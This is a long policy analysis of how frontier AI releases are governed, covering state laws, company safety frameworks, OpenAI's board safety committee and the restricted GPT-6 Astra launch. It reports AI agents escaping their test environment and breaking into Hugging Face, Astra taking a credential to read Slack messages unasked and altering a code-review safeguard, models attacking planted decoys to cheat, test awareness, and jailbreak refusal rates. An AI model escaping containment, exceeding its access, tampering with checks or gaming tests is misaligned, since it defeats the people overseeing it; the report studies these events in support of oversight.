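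SB 53 can still affect a release decision, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. A framework's promise not to release a model under certain conditions therefore has some legal force. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the largest single fine is less than 0.2% of their revenue.

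A law that punishes only broken promises also gives companies a reason to be vague. It is much easier to catch a developer breaking a promise to withhold any model scoring above 60% on a named test than breaking a promise to take "appropriate" action. Disclosure works best when outsiders can compare a promise with what the company did, but such a law does little to encourage promises precise enough for that comparison.

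Federal testing before release began as a voluntary arrangement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements provided for testing and feedback but gave the institute no power to refuse a release. When Cooley wrote in March 2026, there was no federal legislation on frontier models, and the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without replacing them, even the duty to disclose could disappear.

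### How many deaths count as severe

Several of these rules define the harm they are meant to prevent by a number of people and a sum of money. OpenAI appears twice in the table because it uses two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote the second to meet its legal duties in California and the EU.

| Rule | Harm to people | Financial harm | Consequence for release |
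|---|---|---|---|
| Original RAISE Act | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable |
| Amended RAISE Act and SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Assess the risk and disclose how the company manages it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards required at set levels of capability |
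| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | No deployment while residual risk is above an acceptable level |

A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would fall well short of severe harm under OpenAI's 2025 definition but would clearly count under its newer one. A board that asks whether a model could cause severe harm therefore needs to know which definition the staff used.

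A lower threshold does not necessarily make a rule stricter. New York halved its casualty threshold and removed the ban in the same set of amendments. None of the four rules specifies how likely the harm must be. Aviation regulators specify both the accident and how often it may happen, while these texts use words such as "unreasonable", "material" and "acceptable" instead of a probability. Two boards could agree that 50 deaths would be catastrophic and still disagree about whether a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 should stop the release.

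### When companies say they will not release

Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. The framework describes three tiers of capability for some kinds of risk. In the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But the tiers describe what a model can do, and the framework gives no figure for acceptable risk. Even a very high rating does not always block a release, as when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with its cyber capabilities restricted.

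OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier. It has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, which is a sensible safety margin. For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, the company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Manipulation is therefore unlikely to stop a launch under this framework, even if it is formally classed as a systemic risk.

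The 2025 frameworks from Amazon, Google and Meta set different conditions for blocking a model. Amazon said it would not deploy a model that exceeded its risk thresholds unless the model had appropriate safeguards. If a model reached one of Google's critical capability levels, Google allowed its general release only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. Meta planned to withhold a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, and to stop development if the model would uniquely enable such an outcome and Meta could not reduce the risk.

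The differences would matter in a close case. A dispute under Amazon's wording would be about the safeguards, while Google's wording would make a weak safety case enough to withhold the model, even if nobody had shown that the safeguards failed. Meta's word "uniquely" makes it hard to justify stopping development, because a company could argue that a rival's model would make the same attack possible.

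*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined how precise such commitments were in December 2025. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken largely from established industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

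These scores measure what the companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. The benchmark is also demanding, since the older industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so at least some of the vagueness is a choice. The assessment also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

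### Grounds that fall short of catastrophe

Most AI systems could never kill 50 people in a single incident, but some of them can still do serious harm, such as models that score welfare claims or rank job applicants. Other rules cover these systems. The AI Act bans some practices outright, regardless of safety margins or expected benefits. These include certain kinds of social scoring and using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime.

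For many other sensitive uses, the Act requires an assessment. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it and notify the authorities of the results, according to Uuk. This gives a board evidence it might otherwise never see, although an organisation could complete the assessment and still use a poor system.

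US federal agencies work under a more direct rule. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI. This means a system whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum sets seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely impact, including on privacy and civil rights
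- monitor its performance and any harm it does
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene
- offer affected people a remedy or an appeal
- consult users and the public

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements until it does, and must safely discontinue the system if it cannot adequately reduce the risk. An omission can therefore be grounds for stopping a system. A benefits system that makes accurate decisions might still have to stop because claimants have no way to appeal. This is a much lower bar than mass casualties, and it is easier to check because an inspector can find out in an afternoon whether an appeals process exists.

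The memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, and the agency must publish a summary. Limited pilots can also go ahead without every practice in place. The official who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants the system, so it matters whether the written reasons are detailed enough for an outsider to challenge.

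### Five grounds for refusal

Taken together, these rules point to five reasons why a board might refuse a release.

The first ground for blocking a system is the severity of the harm it could cause. The original RAISE Act and OpenAI's definitions start from severity, and company frameworks develop this ground most fully. Severity alone is rarely enough to decide whether to block a system, because a restricted release may prevent most of the harm.

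The written rules give less weight to irreversibility. The EU code lists staged access as a possible safeguard, including not publishing a model's weights at first, but lets the developer decide when this is necessary. Irreversibility is best treated as a reason to demand stronger evidence on the other grounds before release.

If a system would have an unlawful effect, the board has much less room to weigh its harms against its advantages. An agency can't justify illegal discrimination against one group by pointing to faster service for everyone else. The board may still be able to approve a different use of the same software. For example, an agency that can't lawfully use a tool to decide who receives benefits might still be allowed to use it to help staff find missing documents.

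Written rules also treat failed safeguards as grounds for blocking a system. This applies when a model is too capable to release without safeguards and testers have shown that the safeguards don't work. OpenAI's rule on residual risk and Amazon's condition both cover this case. The usual response is to delay release, because engineers may be able to repair the safeguards, or to restrict access to users who would not attack them. A veto makes sense only if repeated repairs fail and release would be unsafe even to a smaller group of users.

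The last ground, inadequate evidence, is easy to underrate because it can apply even when nothing alarming has happened. Google's condition requires an adequate safety case, and M-25-21 requires a test before deployment, so the people who want the release have to supply the proof. The best response is normally to delay the release and name the missing test. If the makers refuse to run it, or no one knows how to, the board has to decide whether to accept the uncertainty, and it probably should not if the system could do catastrophic and permanent harm.

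### Fixed thresholds or judgement

The main argument for a fixed threshold, which Koessler and colleagues made for risk thresholds, is that it leaves managers less room to excuse a bad result afterwards. They must either obey the rule or break it openly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that a company without an explicit limit still has an implied one, which outsiders have to infer from the safeguards it chooses. Writing the limit down also makes it obvious when the company later relaxes it, and gives staff who object to a release something firmer than their own opinion to point to.

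One argument for judgement is that fixed numbers quickly go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code warned that this threshold, which once covered a handful of models, might soon cover hundreds, many of them far from the frontier. A threshold based on a test score can instead miss a dangerous model, if the model does badly on the test but well at the dangerous task the test was meant to represent. OpenAI says that some of its own evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score does not prove the model has it.

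A fixed threshold is useful for making a board stop and examine a system. It is much less useful for choosing between a restricted release, another month of work and a refusal, because that choice depends on who would use the system and what protections are available. A reasonable rule would therefore make "no release" the default once a system crosses the threshold, and require the board to give written reasons and name the new evidence before it allows any exception.

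A board should have more freedom to use its judgement to make a decision stricter than to make it looser. OpenAI used judgement this way when it could not rule out that models had crossed a threshold and treated them as if they had. A board that is too cautious can usually correct the mistake by releasing the system later, but one that wrongly finds reasons to approve a system despite a threshold may not be able to correct it.

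## OpenAI's board committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can halt a model's release even if the model has stayed below every threshold the company set. But managers make the ordinary release decisions on the advice of other managers, so the committee can use its power only if it hears about a problem in time.

### How a decision moves through the company

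Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff normally run automated tests on a new model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the company leaders on the Safety Advisory Group, who judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If the automated results leave too much doubt, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside specialists.

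When a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the residual risk and any notable gaps in the information. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions or stronger protections.

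If a model could help a novice make a known pathogen and testers got past its refusals in an afternoon, the group might propose restricting release to vetted laboratories or delaying it while engineers fix the refusals. The listed options do not include a plain recommendation never to release the model. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That makes sense when a small fix would be enough, but members who think no condition would make the model safe have to go beyond the list to say so.

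The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. That person can accept the residual risk, reject the group's advice or decide without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also chooses the group's chair, who makes the final decisions within the group, and appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may not get another term.

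The case for this arrangement is that one identifiable person is responsible for the outcome, and a divided group can't hold up an urgent decision, including a decision to stop. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2023 version, argued instead that all four groups in the process should have a veto over risky deployments, as well as a "big red button" for emergencies. It compared OpenAI's advisers to the engineers before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, who could warn against the launch but not stop it. Four vetoes would sometimes block a good release but, according to the critique, people would probably voice ordinary disagreements without using their vetoes.

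The Safety and Security Committee can review management's decision on a release and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand. Reversing a release the next day could still prevent most of the harm, unless OpenAI has published the model's weights.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's several changes to its safety rules during 2026 appear to have left this chain of decision in place. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. The new document gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. The Safety and Security Committee sees material changes to the document, but the text describes this as oversight and doesn't mention a vote.

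The August changes followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused some research runs and raised the security standards for its training and test environments. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

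The framework was by then overdue for a revision. Under its 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with "Critical" capability until it has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI expected to write those safeguards before any model reached the level, but GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical" in cybersecurity first. Not For Private Gain objected in early September that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it needed them instead of applying a standard it had already set. A committee reviewing such a model has less to hold management to, because the company made no earlier promise about what would be good enough.

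In late September, OpenAI proposed safety practices for an earlier stage of a model's development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". At the time, the company was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules.

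OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI contains the model in an isolated environment. Before and during staff use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For outside users, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. These reviews should help prevent a board from first considering a system after staff have used it for months. But they help the committee only if it receives the results, and the changes seem to add checks before the final decision without changing who makes it.

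Outside assessors could also help directors, mainly by giving the committee evidence that doesn't pass through the managers who want to launch the model. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI systems. They examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, but have no vote on a release. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

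### The agreements with California and Delaware

The committee's strongest powers come from OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Until October 2025, a nonprofit controlled a for-profit company, which OpenAI wanted to turn into a public benefit corporation, a business with a public purpose written into its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected. According to Fortune (2025), they made oversight by Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, a key part of their agreements to allow the change.

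Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee is part of OpenAI's nonprofit, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even if the risk thresholds would permit the release.

The committee can halt a release even if the model triggers none of the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. This power fills a large gap, because the framework tracks only a few kinds of severe harm and leaves out others, such as political persuasion. The committee could therefore stop a model that was unusually good at manipulating voters. It can also act if it doesn't trust the tests.

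The memorandum also requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that broadly matches or exceeds human abilities) benefits all of humanity. This rule is meant to keep profits from influencing decisions when other people would bear most of the harm.

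However, the rule doesn't make directors cautious. A director may not argue that a delay would cost the company $1 billion in sales, but may argue that patients or cyber defenders need the model now. Anyone who wants to release a model for commercial reasons can usually find such an argument. The rule is most useful when directors have to write down their reasons, because others can then check whether the claimed public benefit is real.

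The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the for-profit company's. The chair may attend all meetings of the for-profit board and its committees, and must receive the information that board regularly gets, plus anything else it receives about AI safety and security. Within a year of the change, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Delaware set out its terms in a Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain compared the two states' documents clause by clause and found that they match on the mission-only rule, the approval right, the separate chair, the power to halt a release and the additional director. The differences it lists are on matters such as keeping the headquarters in California. For release decisions, Delaware's statement therefore mostly gives a second state grounds to act if OpenAI breaks the same promises.

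| Body | Power over a release | Can management override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends deployment, more evaluation or different conditions | Yes |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes management's final decision | This is management's own decision, which the board can reverse |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt the release | No, under the agreements |
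| Nonprofit board | Appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them | No |
| California attorney general | Can go to court over a breach of the memorandum, but doesn't approve models | No |

On paper, the committee has a veto. Its scope is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. OpenAI also has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. Releasing a model that can attack power grids surely counts, but giving a chatbot a more flattering personality might not, even though it could harm some users.

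The nonprofit also has some freedom to change the committee's powers. It must give California advance notice of any material change, but the memorandum doesn't say it needs the state's consent. California could still respond, because OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

### Why the board's earlier information mattered

Before this committee existed, OpenAI already shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor, to review new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft told The New York Times in 2024 that the test hadn't used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had.

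The India test came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, took the company to trial, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that she didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low. She also agreed, as a "speculative opinion", that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

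Her point about precedent is good. If a company skips a review because the model is probably harmless, it has already decided the question the review was meant to answer. It may also still be in the habit of skipping reviews when it has a model that isn't harmless.

Musk's lawyer made a more serious allegation about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. He contended that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept such conduct. But Piedmont Exedra explains that Schizer was assuming the lawyer would prove his facts, so the testimony supports a standard for boards but isn't evidence of whether Altman broke it.

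Former directors gave more direct evidence about what the board knew. Helen Toner testified that management routinely failed to tell directors about major developments, including the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). California Insider reported that Shivon Zilis, also on the board at the time, gave the same example when she explained her concerns about Altman's leadership. Their agreement on a specific fact is stronger evidence than general complaints about trust.

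In recorded testimony, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, complained more broadly that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). The board had removed Altman in November 2023, accusing him of not being consistently candid, and he returned within days. On the stand, Altman described "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but said he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

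The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman on Musk's claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict didn't settle whether the board received enough information to oversee a release. That depends less on whether anyone meant to deceive the directors than on whether they knew about a launch beforehand, because a board that learns of a product from social media can't restrict, delay or refuse it, whatever its formal powers.

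OpenAI then rebuilt its oversight in stages. When it created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included its chief scientist and head of security (Carrier Management, 2024). Executives bring technical knowledge to such a committee, but they also review their own work. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body under Kolter. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Senior management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, according to The Decoder. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was saying that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. The state agreements later that year made this power more secure and clarified that it did not depend on the thresholds.

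### What the committee has done with its power

The committee has delayed some releases, according to sworn testimony, but there is no public record of it permanently blocking one. Kolter testified in court in May 2026 about the two formal requests for delay (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

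This is better evidence than a written power that nobody has used. It also suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release, although the Preparedness Framework doesn't require it to. But Kolter did not publicly identify the models, the dates or the concerns, so both delays could have prevented a serious mistake or just given staff another week to finish a report. Any connection to the two postponements of OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025, which Altman announced himself, would also be a guess.

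According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after alignment tests and attributed the delay to concerns from its researchers. The company's head of safety systems explained the decision. The board committee may have been involved, but the article doesn't attribute the decision to it.

The lack of vetoes may mean that managers fix or withdraw weak proposals because they know the committee could refuse them, in which case the power works without a formal veto. It may also mean that the committee rarely challenges a proposal that management really wants. Kolter's testimony gives some support to the first, more favourable reading, since requests for data did delay models. Knowing what happened when the committee and the chief executive disagreed would show which reading is right, but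 no such case is public.

After releasing a model, OpenAI could report whether the committee had asked for a delay, how long the delay lasted and what kind of evidence ended it, without exposing anything dangerous. The California memorandum already requires the for-profit company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain in the first report how the committee has used its authority.

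### Overlapping directors and dependence on management

When Not For Private Gain examined the two boards in early September, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the for-profit board. Most members of the nonprofit board, which oversees the company, therefore also help run it. OpenAI had until late October to name the additional nonprofit-only director and had not yet done so. Two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

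The agreements partly address this. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, and the mission-only rule applies to their safety decisions on either board. A majority of the for-profit board must also be independent of management. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI easily meets this requirement if independence only means not being an employee. But the for-profit board decides whether a director's outside interests could affect their judgement, and the advocates argue that most directors have business ties that might.

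I expect overlapping membership to matter most in close cases. A director with a conflict of interest would probably still vote to stop a model that could plainly help kill thousands of people. But if the evidence is ambiguous and a delay would hurt an important product, the same director may find the reassuring interpretation more convincing without noticing why.

The committee's dependence on management for information is harder to fix. According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams that cover evaluations, safeguards, alignment and investigations. They give the committee far more expertise than a few part-time directors could have alone, but they work for the company whose releases the committee reviews. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called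 the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may only have meant that the nonprofit doesn't do the technical work. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the remark shows how OpenAI sees the nonprofit's role.

The Hugging Face incident shows how a warning can fail to reach senior levels. A team at OpenAI noticed as early as May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but didn't understand what this meant. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After the attack in July, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It isn't public whether the committee heard about any of the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

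Kolter's right to attend the for-profit board's meetings would not necessarily have helped. It entitles him to the information that board receives, but managers can't tell a board about a danger they haven't recognised. The committee can demand reports, but it has to know enough to ask for the right ones. A few staff who answered only to the committee could read incident logs and talk to researchers between meetings. The California memorandum already requires the for-profit company to provide, without charge, the personnel and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

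The incident also happened before any release, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented it. But the committee's remit covers the safety of model development as well as deployment. If the approval right extends equally far, the committee could refuse to let a risky evaluation resume. OpenAI's cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, three days after agents had crashed an internal server. Whether the committee could block such a restart in practice depends on the unpublished contract and on someone telling the committee beforehand.

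## GPT-6 Astra: released with its cyber capabilities restricted

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in the company's framework. Management made the decision, although the board committee could have halted the release. Most users received a version that refused nearly all offensive security work, and OpenAI reserved fuller access for security professionals it had vetted. Such limits are well suited to preventing misuse, but it is less clear that they help when a model does something nobody asked for, which was the problem OpenAI had faced in July.

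### The Hugging Face incident and the pause in training

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had been working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Fortune (2026) described the agents as a swarm acting autonomously. The incident centered on the most difficult exercises, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). No user had requested the attack, so checking users' identities would not have prevented it.

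The incident did not involve Astra, but it changed how OpenAI developed the model. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered some of Astra's training. A larger training run, for future versions of Astra, did not restart until 28 August.

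On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert assessments. It increased its testing of safeguards and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, which it had never given a model before, and it released Astra two days later.

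### What Critical means and how OpenAI reached the rating

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help. Such attacks are called zero-day exploits because the software's makers have had no time to fix the flaw. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, one level lower, at "High".

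Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. That result is weaker than it looks because the flaws were already public, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of them in training. In one exercise, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

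The expert assessments came closer to the definition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both well defended, and told it to work out for itself how to attack them. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that this version lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

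Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 exercises on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found a severe flaw in a widely used cloud database. But it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any of the seven exercises in the top category, "Elite".

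Two successes against well-defended targets are not "many", so concluding from the public evidence that the first condition was met requires some extrapolation. OpenAI was still right to choose the higher rating, because a company that waited for successes against dozens of critical systems would learn of the danger very late.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards before work on a Critical model could continue. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it issued the August warning, but it did not halt all work on Astra. Training and tests that met the new security requirements continued, while many others stayed paused. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until the right safeguards were in place, a weaker commitment than halting it.

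A board would do better to apply the duty to halt from the day that staff can no longer rule out Critical capability, rather than from the day the company confirms the rating. Otherwise, any company could avoid a halt by delaying the formal rating until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI could argue that the duty never took effect for GPT-6 Astra, because in August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and it confirmed the rating on the same day that it declared the safeguards good enough.

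In August, OpenAI changed its working practices. It required stronger isolation for model-written code, and network controls designed so that a single breach would not open a route to the internet. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. If the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. The company also asked for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and limited Astra's internal use for a period before letting more staff use it as a coding agent.

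OpenAI approved Astra before it had published the new version of the Preparedness Framework that was to bring these measures together. It argued instead that the safeguards met the framework's general test, which is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI divided that risk into two pathways:

- someone uses Astra to attack well-defended critical systems
- Astra takes harmful action that no authorised user requested

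For the first, staff judged how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money needed to cause each of three disasters: a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars. For the second, the company relied mainly on training the model to respect its limits, with monitoring as an additional safeguard.

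This is a sensible way to divide the problem, and few companies have published as much about a release. But the public summary doesn't quantify the residual risk or describe a result that would have led OpenAI to refuse to release the model. The full Safeguards Report is private because parts of it could help attackers. These omissions give some support to Not For Private Gain's objection that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards.

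### What the refusal tests measured

OpenAI tested refusals with a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, and Sol refused 59%.

The comparison exaggerates the improvement because other AI models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol faced attacks aimed at models like itself. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra's high score isn't only due to having seen the same attacker before.

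For a determined attacker, the 8.5% that got through matters more than the gap between the models. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is rarely enough for a serious attack. Even so, with 8.5% getting through, OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

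The test covered Astra without the protections it has in public use. These include classifiers that check the model's internal activity for harmful content and a second model that can block a response. OpenAI can also make Astra more cautious for accounts it considers risky, and can suspend or ban those accounts.

Four private companies attacked the model with these protections in place, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though they could see which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with cyberattacks. The company added protections against them and kept testing. These results are fairly strong evidence that misuse would be difficult at launch, but they also suggest that people will keep finding new ways around the protections.

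### What the decoy test measured

OpenAI based another test on the Hugging Face incident. It used the hardest ExploitGym exercises and planted decoys in the surrounding test system that a model could attack to get the answer dishonestly. Sol attacked the decoys in about 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. When OpenAI ran an updated version of the test later in September, Sol's rate was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero.

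Both models ran without their production cyber safeguards, so the figures show how they tended to act when those safeguards could not stop them. OpenAI had penalised Astra for cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but had not trained it on decoys of this kind. The result is more impressive because Astra had to apply that training in an unfamiliar setting.

Still, the test involved only two planted services. Astra also considered in its reasoning whether the exercises were deliberately impossible, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research had the same problem in its tests for deception and sabotage, where Astra's reasoning showed that it knew it was being evaluated in 41% of runs at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Partly for that reason, and partly because it had only three days, Apollo did not consider the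 low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work better shows what misconduct might look like in practice. Astra drew 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks. In one case, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it altered a safeguard against unreviewed code going live. At the same rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, although OpenAI cautions that its staff's work differs from that of outside users. The tasks did not have to involve hacking, so a restriction on cyber requests would not necessarily have stopped any of them.

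### Who received which capabilities

On release day, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Access to the model did not automatically include its advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend from the first testers to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, a tier of the programme.

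Astra completed far more requests for work that can serve either attack or defence with Daybreak Blue than with ordinary access. It completed 92% of requests to build a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, with Daybreak Blue and 2.4% with ordinary access. For red-teaming, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, the figures were 76.9% and 7.4%. Ordinary users also could not use Astra to search for flaws on a large scale or combine several flaws into one attack.

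Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed only 3.5% of the requests in a further test of advanced security work. Daybreak Red, the programme's other tier, was much more permissive, but it offered an older model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, when OpenAI announced the two tiers in August. That model answered 95% of advanced requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI thus restricted Astra more than a weaker model, which was a reasonable way to help defenders while it learned how the stronger one behaved.

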